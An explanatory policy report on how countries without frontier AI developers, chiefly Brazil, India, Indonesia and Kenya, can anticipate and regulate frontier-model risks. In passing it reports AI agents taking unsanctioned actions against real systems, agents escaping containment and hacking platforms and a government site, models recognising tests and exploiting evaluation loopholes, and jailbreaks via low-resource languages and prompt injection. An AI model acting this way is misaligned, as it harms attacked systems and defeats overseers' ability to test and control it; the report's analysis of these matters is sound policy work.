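# How governments without frontier AI labs can anticipate and regulate risks from frontier models

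## Frontier models and the states that host no company building them

A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, train the AI models that can write, program, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. People use these models in nearly every country, and the harm they can do, whether a fraud, a cyberattack or a wrong medical answer, falls where the users and victims live. Most governments therefore face a technology whose developers are subject to another country's laws. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya are in this position, and all four nominated members to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that Bengio, Clare and colleagues published in February 2026. Use is still uneven. Bengio and colleagues judged that probably fewer than one person in ten used AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America,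 compared with more than half in some countries.

### The models, their makers and their users

The EU AI Act of 2024 made "general-purpose AI" a legal category (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that learns from a large amount of data by self-supervision, shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Self-supervision means that the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without a person labelling each example. Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, fits the definition because the same model can draft a contract, correct a program and explain a blood test, whereas software that can only find tuberculosis in chest X-rays does not.

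A frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best models of late 2026 work as agents, taking actions on a computer over many steps, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

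The company that trains a model is its developer, which many laws call a "provider". Anthropic is the developer of Claude. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model, or a product built on one, in its own work or services. Brazilian courts that adopt AI tools are deployers. Since 2025, a resolution of the National Council of Justice, which oversees them, has imposed duties on them when they adopt such tools.

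Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough computing power can then run, test and alter the model, which is called open-weight. Jacaranda Health, a maternal-health organisation in Kenya, adapted one such model, Meta's Llama, to answer mothers' questions in Swahili. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with Claude, because customers can only send it inputs and read its outputs.

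An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it will do, or how well its safeguards hold. The tester may be the developer, a private group or a safety institute. A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and advises government, but in most countries it has no power to compel developers. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. Its evaluations can reveal behaviour that nobody asked for. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

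### Why a product inherits what its model can do

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In post-training, the developer sets the model tasks, rewards successful attempts (reinforcement learning), and teaches it to refuse some requests. The parameters stop changing when the developer stops training the model.

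A bank or a school that builds a product on a finished model adds instructions, documents and perhaps some tools, but doesn't change the model's parameters. If the model learned in training to find flaws in software, that skill is present in the model behind a homework helper as well as behind a programming tool, and the homework helper's maker may not know about it. A regulator who inspects the homework helper will probably not find out either, because the model has many uses and no single application shows them all. Schwab and colleagues point out that whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but offenders can produce the imagery wherever the model is available. This is the main argument for placing separate legal duties on the model and its developer, in addition to those on products and deployers.

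A model's capabilities can still grow after release. A deployer can get more out of the same parameters by letting the model use more computing power on each answer, a technique that Bengio and colleagues list among the causes of recent gains. Anyone who holds an open-weight model can also train it further, sometimes to remove its refusals. But these later gains build on the developer's training, in which a foreign government has no role.

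### Two legal thresholds, and what they miss

Legislators wanted a way to pick out the riskiest models before anyone had tested them, and they settled on the amount of computation that goes into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for the total is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text, often a short word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations.

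That model would fall just short of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities and so carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across a whole sector or society, and it imposes extra duties on the developer. California, home to most of the leading American developers, set its threshold ten times higher. Senate Bill 53 of 2025 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a "foundation model", roughly another name for a general-purpose model, trained using more than 10^26 operations.

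Training computation was a fair proxy for a model's capability when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pretraining then accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and more of it reliably produced a more capable model. Developers have since come to rely on reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Rules written around pretraining often don't count these methods. Even supporters of thresholds meant them as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using them to decide which models deserve a closer look through notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and urged regulators to update the numbers and add other measures.

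On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026). He adds that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. Kaplan credits better algorithms, but still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

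The same disclosure illustrates how much post-training can improve a model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than the company's reasoning model o3 after pretraining but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149. These comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different text and the index scores come from tests run under different settings.

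A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the low totals include post-training, so they apparently don't result from a narrow way of counting. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Fable and Mythos, to exceed 10^26, which seems plausible. Even so, California's definition of a frontier model leaves out most of a leading developer's releases for the year. The European threshold works better because a model under 10^26 can still be well over 10^25. European regulators can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

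A fixed threshold may cover too many models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Many of those would no longer be near the frontier by then, and the threshold can also miss a new model that is efficient enough to fall below it.

Crossing a compute threshold also doesn't settle whether a particular duty applies. When OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, California's government said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In November 2026, California's governor put forward recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and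 deployment (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Few other governments have copied the numerical approach. Schwab and colleagues found a definition of general-purpose AI, or of a sub-class such as generative AI, in seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but only the European Union and South Korea used a quantitative trigger. The other fifteen, among them Brazil, India and Kenya, define the technology by a written description, by the kind of content it produces, or by both. Kaplan's figures do not undermine these definitions, but their weakness is that a developer has to judge whether they fit its model. A numerical threshold is hard for a government with no frontier company at home to verify, because the developer knows how much computation it used, while outsiders mostly have estimates of the kind Kaplan says ran too high.

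### Which states host no frontier developer

A state without a frontier developer is a country where no company trains frontier models, so its government cannot regulate these models where they are made. Such states vary widely in wealth and include both Switzerland and Kenya.

"Middle power" is a narrower term. Writers on AI policy have often used it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, which excludes Kenya. Schwab and colleagues redefine it as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can partly shape how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. A small country with none of these would be a state without a frontier developer but not a middle power. "Global South" is a looser term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, which hold no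 common position on AI. It includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya but not France or Canada, although those two also lack a frontier developer on most counts.

France and Canada are hard to classify. Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both countries among the states without a frontier developer because, on published estimates, neither company had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. That test looks weak after Kaplan's statement, since a country whose only developer had made most of the 2026 Claude models, and nothing larger, would also fail it. Capability is the better standard. The most capable models still come mostly from the United States and China, so France and Canada probably still belong among the states without a frontier developer.

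The level of capability that counts as frontier keeps rising, however, so a national company can improve every year and still fall further behind. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It can also be hard to say which country a developer belongs to. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, under the United Kingdom, where it has its headquarters. But its owner is American, and Schwab and colleagues count the United Kingdom among the states that host no frontier developer.

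India is further from the frontier than France, but it has its own developers. Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, train models with an emphasis on Indian languages. The Indian government can therefore question a domestic developer, see how training works and build expertise in it. It does not have this access to the American and Chinese models that set the frontier, so for risks that appear first in those models, India is in the position of a state without a frontier developer.

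### The four countries

The table gives each country's starting position. The safety-institute column shows the situation at the end of 2025. The last column covers the international network of safety institutes, which governments founded in November 2024. The network runs joint tests of models and has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since late 2025.

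| Country | Population | Domestic model-building | Main legal instrument | Safety institute | Founding member of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | about 213 million | Portuguese-language models, such as Maritaca AI's Sabiá | Bill 2338 of 2023, not yet law on 30 July 2026 | None | No |
| India | about 1.46 billion | Sarvam and BharatGen train their own models | AI governance guidelines of 2025, not binding | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced in 2025 | No |
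| Indonesia | about 285 million | Sahabat-AI, which adapts foreign open-weight models to local languages | A presidential regulation, in place of an act of parliament | None | No |
| Kenya | about 57 million | Mostly adaptation of open-weight models, as at Jacaranda Health | AI Bill of 2026, not yet law on 30 July 2026 | None | Yes |

Regulatory ambition does not rise with a country's size in this group. Schwab and colleagues scored twenty jurisdictions, not including Indonesia, on economic weight, defence, computing infrastructure, diplomacy and other measures of standing. France scored highest, at 8.15, and Kenya lowest, at 3.42. Yet Kenya is a member of the network despite not having had an institute to represent it, and its bill contains some of the most demanding duties on developers that the study found.

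## Whether safety concerns in the Global South differ from those of frontier states

Officials and researchers often say that AI safety means something different in the Global South, but they disagree about how. Some think the harms differ in kind, so that a poor country has to worry about welfare algorithms and a rich one about engineered viruses. Others think the harms are the same but reach more people in poorer countries, or that the state there can do less about them. A more modest view is that the harms are the same everywhere, but a government with little money has to deal with other problems first.

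A formula from disaster research helps to keep these views apart:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A hazard is anything that can do harm, exposure is how many people it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly it hurts each of them. The claim that the Global South faces different kinds of harm from frontier states is about hazards. Arguments about weak institutions or crowded cities are about exposure and vulnerability. The argument about budgets doesn't depend on a difference in risk, because two governments facing identical risks can still spend differently if one of them would save more lives by buying vaccines.

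Each kind of difference calls for different policies. If the hazards differ, foreign tests of frontier models are mostly irrelevant, and a country needs institutions that study the hazards it faces. If exposure or vulnerability differs, it needs much the same tests, adapted to its languages and public services, as well as hospitals, banks and electoral commissions that can better withstand the damage. If only the ranking of hazards differs, it can reasonably leave most of the testing to richer governments and ask for the results.

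### Systems outside the safety institutes' mandate

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) make the fullest case that safety concerns in the Global South differ in kind from those of frontier states. They start from the software that governments in the Global South already use. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the Latin American public sector alone, mainly in social protection, health, education, justice and policing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that safety institutes study what frontier models could do in biology, cyberattacks and election interference, or whether people could lose control of them, but have no mandate over the systems that already allocate welfare, health care and credit. They conclude that none of the institutions created by the current wave of AI governance can reach the most consequential gap in AI accountability.

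Their best evidence is an audit of a child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country. The system scores 3.9 million children on 280 variables and suggests alerts for the 5 per cent with the highest scores. It predicts whether the state will place a child in a programme that separates the child from the family, which happens to about 3 children in 1,000. Its reported area under the ROC curve was 0.94, which means that when one child who was later separated is compared with one who was not, the system gives the separated child the higher score 94 per cent of the time. At the alert threshold, however, it caught only 73 per cent of the separations.

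On these figures, about 300 of every 100,000 children will enter a separation programme. The system flags 5,000 children, including 219 of the 300, and misses the other 81. Roughly 96 of every 100 alerts concern a child who will not enter a programme. The auditors also found that the designers chose separation as the target because the model could predict it best, although many children suffer severe abuse without entering such a programme. Children aged 16 and 17 were missing from the training data, yet the system scores them every month.

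A second audit covered Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals that a patient may deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 68 per cent of the men and 39 per cent of the women. That result comes from 2,874 records at one hospital, so each age group must be fairly small. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

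They write for the Eticas Foundation, which carried out many of these evaluations and would benefit if funders followed their main recommendation to require and pay for more of them. The institutions that commissioned the child-welfare audit never released the report, so outsiders cannot check its figures. Still, the findings are specific and technically plausible, and they support the premise that deployed systems can do serious harm unnoticed.

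Galdon Clavell and Magaard mistakenly describe the International AI Safety Report as the first report of the international network of safety institutes, and treat its focus on frontier models as a sign of what the network neglects. Governments asked for the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a year before they founded the network. Yoshua Bengio chairs an independent writing team, and Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montréal. The report is therefore poor evidence of what the institutes may examine, although most of them have little to do with welfare or credit systems.

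The bigger difficulty is that rich countries use the same kinds of systems. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has scored child-welfare referrals with a predictive model since 2016. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered by the law had published one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard concede that the difference between North and South "is one of degree". They answer that rich countries have other layers of scrutiny beneath the safety institutes, such as the 524 British firms that sold AI assurance in 2024, while most of the Global South has none. That is a good argument for a difference in capacity, but the hazard is the same.

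Most of the systems in their audits are narrow statistical models. A government that accepts every finding about them still needs to know whether a frontier model can help someone attack its power grid. The two problems overlap where public services build on general-purpose models. Eticas assessed a platform that gives farmers advice in Kenya and in the Indian state of Bihar. Its developers had checked its answers using curated questions and arranged for people to review sensitive topics, but they had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries, so more such public services will probably depend on a frontier model.

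### Data labour, languages, fraud and surveillance

The harm from data labelling comes closest to being different in kind. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Nairobi had read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, through the outsourcing company Sama, for less than two dollars an hour. This harm falls on people who may never use the model, and because it comes from making the model, no test of the finished product would detect it. But Kenya can address it with ordinary labour law, because the workplace is in Nairobi even though the developer is in San Francisco.

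Weaker safeguards in some languages affect both local users and everyone else. Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests largely with examples in English and a few other major languages, and models refuse less reliably in languages with little training text. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach tested OpenAI's GPT-4 with 520 harmful requests. It complied with fewer than 1 per cent in English, but with 79 per cent when an attacker could try several low-resource languages, such as Zulu and Guarani. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to the problem's present size. The international network has since tested newer models in several languages.

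An attacker does not need to speak Zulu to exploit this, since software can translate in both directions. Anyone in the world can therefore exploit a gap in Zulu, which gives American and British institutes their own reasons to care about it. The harm to ordinary users is more local. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that test sets for most African languages are limited or absent, so a product can pass every available test and still give a mother or a farmer dangerous advice in their own language.

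Social media companies had this problem earlier, with simpler models. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2020 Meta's moderation software in the Middle East and North Africa wrongly flagged posts 77 per cent of the time, while in Ethiopia the company failed to catch hate speech during the Tigray war. In India, three academic audits found that commercial face and speech recognition performed much worse on Indian faces and voices. None of these systems was a frontier model, but they suggest that errors in poorly covered populations can include both blocking harmless speech and missing dangerous speech.

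Fraud is a hazard in both the Global South and frontier states. Segun and colleagues describe criminals in Ghana using deepfakes to pose as relatives in mobile-money scams. Bengio and colleagues, whose report focuses on the frontier, list scams, fraud and blackmail first among malicious uses. Voice-cloning scams work much the same way in Accra and Ohio, though victims' chances of recovering their money may differ.

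Surveillance raises another difficulty because the government often deploys it. A court-ordered examination in 2022 found that Buenos Aires had used its facial recognition system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law allowed searches only for people on that list. Ugandan police say facial recognition cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists there fear the police will use the cameras against the opposition. When officials in such a country leave surveillance off a list of AI risks, that is only weak evidence that their citizens don't fear it.

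### Exposure and weak institutions

Segun and colleagues, most of them from African universities and research centres, accept the hazards identified in the 2025 International AI Safety Report and follow its division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They argue that the same technology can do more damage in African countries because these countries have weaker protections and fewer resources. The table lists the main risks they consider more serious for African countries.

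| Risk | Why the harm may be greater | Evidence from Segun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Countries have courted outsourcing work that AI can do | An industry body counts almost two million digital workers in Kenya |
| Climate and water | Africa already bears a disproportionate burden from climate change, and data centres need cooling water | The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projects 1.7 gigatonnes of extra carbon dioxide from AI between 2025 and 2030 |
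| Electronic waste | Informal recyclers handle old hardware, and only 11 African countries have national rules on it | The Agbogbloshie dump in Accra receives an estimated 15,000 tons |
| Elections and ethnic conflict | Democratic institutions are fragile and many people get information from social media | Altered audio clips spread during Kenya's 2022 election |
| Fraud and cyberattacks | Financial technology has grown quickly, while enforcement of data protection is weak | Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last quarter of 2024 |
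| Surveillance | Many leaders do not tolerate opposition | Police cameras in Uganda and Zimbabwe alarm activists |

The evidence is uneven. The count of 840 million threats does not measure how many attacks succeeded or how much they cost. The tonnage at Agbogbloshie covers all discarded electronics, and Segun and colleagues give no figure for AI's share. They also say that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened the Tigray war, but the BBC report they cite is about Facebook's algorithms amplifying what people had posted, and the war ended the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

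An IMF study cited to support the claim that AI threatens jobs more in the Global South partly contradicts it. The study estimated that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies but only 26 per cent in low-income countries, where more people farm or trade informally. The claim is more convincing for places like Nairobi, where many young people do entry-level work for foreign clients, and for states that cannot pay for retraining or unemployment benefits.

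Low use of AI limits some harms, but many can affect people who do not use it. If fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of Africa, fewer people can receive bad medical advice from a chatbot or become dependent on one. But a thief can clone the voice of someone who has never used a chatbot, and a company in London can replace a call centre in Accra with AI without consulting anyone in Ghana. This distinction helps governments set priorities, because harms to users will grow with adoption, while harms from attackers and foreign employers may arrive earlier.

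Segun and colleagues base their claim that governments have less capacity on the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries. Only 11 of the 41 African states in it showed any activity on safety, accuracy or reliability, and only Kenya showed activity in all three categories: government frameworks, government actions and work outside government. The index counts even modest evidence, such as a passage in Kenya's Digital Masterplan that calls for a future national AI plan. The survey period ended in November 2023, before South Africa published its draft framework. The index also measures attention more than ability. Computing power is a better indicator of ability, and Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for local researchers to run automated tests on frontier models.

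Their proposals are consistent with concerns that differ in degree rather than kind, since most would be familiar to a British official apart from the focus on African languages and the emphasis on social and economic harm. They include an African safety institute, benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, a system to detect deepfakes and disinformation early, public education about AI, and an annual African Union forum, all within a human-rights approach. The institute would test locally developed models and also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones.

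Exposure also matters for catastrophic risks, which people often treat as a concern for frontier states. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), in *India's AI Gambit*, a paper from the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai, argue that AI could let terrorists design pathogens with less money and expertise than before, and without smuggling anyone across a border. India's dense population, thin rural health care and porous borders would then help an outbreak spread. They also worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

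The premise about terrorists is the weak one, because Waslekar and colleagues assert that AI helps them without showing how much. But others share the worry. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after failing to rule out, in their own tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The point about exposure is sound however much AI helps. An engineered outbreak would probably kill more people in Bihar than in Bavaria, and no one in Bihar would have had a say in how the developer trained the model.

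The earlier paper *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) went further, arguing that a country in the Global South might play a part in the development of a dangerous, misaligned AI, for example if a developer needed to train a model on that country's physical environment. This argument is conditional and concerns a distant possibility, and its supporters were still looking for ways to persuade policymakers. India and Kenya have reason to care about catastrophic risk even without it, since a catastrophe can harm a country that played no part in causing it.

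### What governments put first

Official statements mostly support the view that governments see the same harms but rank them differently. In a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, called safety and security critical priorities. He endorsed model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take a specific precaution if its model reaches a given capability. He also wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness", and asked for fair access to computing power and data.

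The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and China, adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The statement, which applies only to non-military uses, is mostly about access to technology, each state's right to make its own rules, and a central role for the United Nations. It also covers fraud, cybercrime, biased algorithms, disinformation, job losses and environmental damage, and calls on countries to address "both immediate and long-term risks". BRICS ministers reaffirmed it in 2026, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

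In the passage on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work, the leaders called for a prudent approach. They warned that a few actors would control such a system and make other countries dependent on them, but did not mention that people might lose control of it. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was blunter at the same summit and warned against AI as "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. The governments may disagree with many frontier researchers about what the hazard is, and a difference in budgets would not explain that disagreement.

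Spending is a better test of a government's priorities than its statements. Brazil's national AI plan commits about 4.25 billion dollars through 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard calculate that less than half of one per cent of it, or at most 21 million dollars, goes to oversight and governance. They put the average budget of a safety institute at 10 million dollars. If that is a yearly figure, running an average institute for five years would cost 50 million dollars, which is about 1.2 per cent of Brazil's plan and about 4 per cent of India's 1.25 billion dollar national AI mission. Kenya is constrained by a lack of money, but Brazil and India have the money and have chosen to spend it on other parts of AI.

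Ranking frontier testing low can still be sensible. When Britain's institute tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the result holds for India too, so repeating the test in India adds little. But the British institute is unlikely to check how the model behaves in Bhojpuri or whether it can find flaws in an Indian payment system. A government that gives frontier testing low priority should therefore drop the duplicate tests first and keep the ones that no one else will do. It also needs access to the foreign results, which no poor country can take for granted.

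Some Indian scholars reject frontier risk as a priority. They argue that talk of extreme danger distracts from access, affordability and control over data. Waslekar and colleagues call this argument valid but say it neglects long-term threats to national security. They note that the Indian government's guidelines of November 2025 mention both national security and AI systems that go out of control, so officials are ahead of the scholars on this point. Waslekar and colleagues want a unit on extreme AI threats within the National Security Council, and a national security impact report for every domestic or imported model. These are a think tank's proposals, though a retired Indian ambassador wrote the foreword and supported the idea of impact reports.

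One reply to the budget argument is that India could do nothing about an uncontrollable AI system after someone had built it, so all useful spending has to come before then. This is a fair objection to a government that ranks risks only by the damage they have done so far. But it doesn't settle how much India should spend, because prevention depends mainly on decisions in the United States and China.

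### Who chooses the subject

What counts as "AI safety" depends partly on who sets the agenda. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) find that Western governments and large technology companies dominate the discussion. They use "Global Majority" to mean countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. Britain, South Korea and France led the early AI summits, with what Okolo and Raji call "a glaring absence of Global Majority leadership". Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but by July 2025 no Global Majority country had signed it.

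If frontier states choose the topics, a government that raises anything else will seem to have unusual concerns, even when people in London or Chicago share them. For example, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on frontier risks and to complement the work of a new United Nations panel. The report's advisory panel, which included nominees from Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya, gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided the content.

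India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, by Rai, a former auditor general of India and an enthusiast for the summit, describes how the hosts widened a discussion that had centred on frontier risks to include farming, health care, education and technology sharing. The summit's declaration kept the language of safety. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but made no concrete commitments, according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026). With a Global South government in the chair, the summit added development to the agenda and dropped nothing. This fits the view that the Global South and frontier states have different priorities better than the view that they have different kinds of concerns. But the declaration is weak evidence,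 because the United States and China could both sign it so easily.

Frontier states have also raised everyday harms. The declaration from Bletchley Park, the summit that did most to define frontier safety, also mentioned human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Through BRICS, China joined Brazil and India in listing fraud, bias and lost jobs as concerns. The 2026 Safety Report has sections on the labour market and human autonomy as well as on weapons and loss of control.

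### Disagreements within the Global South

Regional bodies in the Global South classify AI risks differently from one another. Okolo and Raji compare three of their documents. The African Union's 2024 strategy lists environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) sorts systems into minimal, medium and high risk according to how much human control they need, which is closer to the European method. Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted a declaration in Santiago in 2023 that follows UNESCO's human-rights principles and has no risk categories.

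African governments have also been inconsistent in how much they emphasize safety. In its AI strategy, the African Union called for technical safety standards, an annual conference on AI safety and an expert group on peace and security. Less than a year later, 49 African states endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali, and Segun and colleagues observe that it contained little about safety. Its best-known proposal was a $60 billion fund for AI infrastructure and companies.

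Governments also disagree about where to deal with these risks. Brazil, India and Indonesia signed the BRICS call to put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and avoid fragmentation. Kenya joined the international network of safety institutes, most of whose members are rich countries. It has also hosted an African consultation on the responsible military use of AI, a subject that the BRICS leaders kept out of their statement. The parliaments of Brazil and South Africa have debated future high-impact systems at length, but Waslekar and colleagues complain that India's has never held a dedicated debate on AI.

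Public opinion is just as divided. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between January and April 2025, interviewing people face to face in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and polled Americans separately. Across all 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned.

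Concern about AI does not track wealth across these countries. About half of adults in both the United States and Brazil were mainly concerned, while Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports 19 per cent in India and 16 per cent in South Korea. The question was about daily life, so the answers don't show whether people in any of these countries fear engineered viruses more than biased welfare systems.

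Low concern may also reflect low awareness. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports that 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with roughly half of adults in countries such as Japan, Germany and France. South Korea's low level of concern suggests that awareness isn't the whole explanation.

A newer poll suggests that concern about AI is rising. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third named the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named immigration, energy security or rivalry between great powers. That figure combines rich and poor countries, so it cannot show whether Indians are still as relaxed about AI as they were in early 2025.

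## How a government can see risks coming from models built abroad

A government with no frontier developer and no special access to models can still learn a lot from published sources. Developers publish test results when they release a model, and some safety institutes publish theirs. Two international panels summarise the research, and private groups track capabilities and accidents. Most of this information is free, but it arrives late and mostly describes models that people can already use. Unreleased models can cause harm too, as when an agent running on a model that OpenAI had not released broke into an Australian government website in June 2026.

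### System cards and institute reports

When a leading developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that describes its tests, the results and the safeguards it added. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it added extra safeguards because of the risk of biological weapons, and anyone in Nairobi or Jakarta could read why the same day.

A model card is most useful to a foreign government as a list of what worries the developer. The developer chooses the tests, so the card is no more likely than a British institute's report to cover the country's languages or payment systems. The developer releases the card with the model, so the government has no time to prepare for that model, but it gets some warning of what cheaper and open-weight models will be able to do later.

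Safety institutes' reports are more independent than developers' because the institutes have no product to sell. Britain's institute even disclosed unsanctioned actions that AI agents took during its own evaluations. But institutes often depend on developers for early access, and they have good reason to leave out details that would help an attacker. Governments abroad therefore see an institute's conclusions but can check them only by running their own tests.

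A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whether a developer or an institute runs it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A foreign reader can therefore give more weight to results that show a dangerous capability than to results that don't. If a system card shows that a model broke into a simulated network, the model can do it, but a failure could mean either that it lacks the skill or that it held back, and the reader can't tell which from the card.

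Tests can also miss a sudden jump, partly because of simple arithmetic. A cyberattack is a chain of steps, and one failure can end it. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes an attack of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. For an attack of twenty steps:

0.80^20 ≈ 0.01  0.95^20 ≈ 0.36  0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

A model that improves from 80 to 95 per cent on single steps looks only moderately better on a test of those steps, but it goes from almost never finishing the attack to finishing it about a third of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because real agents can retry a failed step. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* made a related point about a rogue agent that had obtained credentials and moved through several systems. The danger developed over a sequence of actions, which a single benchmark score cannot measure,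 and the same agent might behave very differently with other tools or safeguards.

### Two scientific panels

A government that cannot pay people to follow every system card can use the International AI Safety Report in place of much of that reading. More than thirty people write the report, and outside specialists review early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to government-nominated experts, companies, civil society groups, and senior advisers such as Teresa Ludermir of Brazil's Federal University of Pernambuco. NASSCOM, India's software industry association, and the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi both reviewed the 2026 edition. A country takes part mainly by nominating an expert, which costs little and gives its officials someone in the country who has seen the drafts.

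In that edition, Bengio and colleagues conclude that capabilities are rising quickly but unevenly and that evidence of real harm is growing for several risks. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues say progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply, and they do not predict which. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: an early rule may lock in a measure that does not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. They make no policy recommendations.

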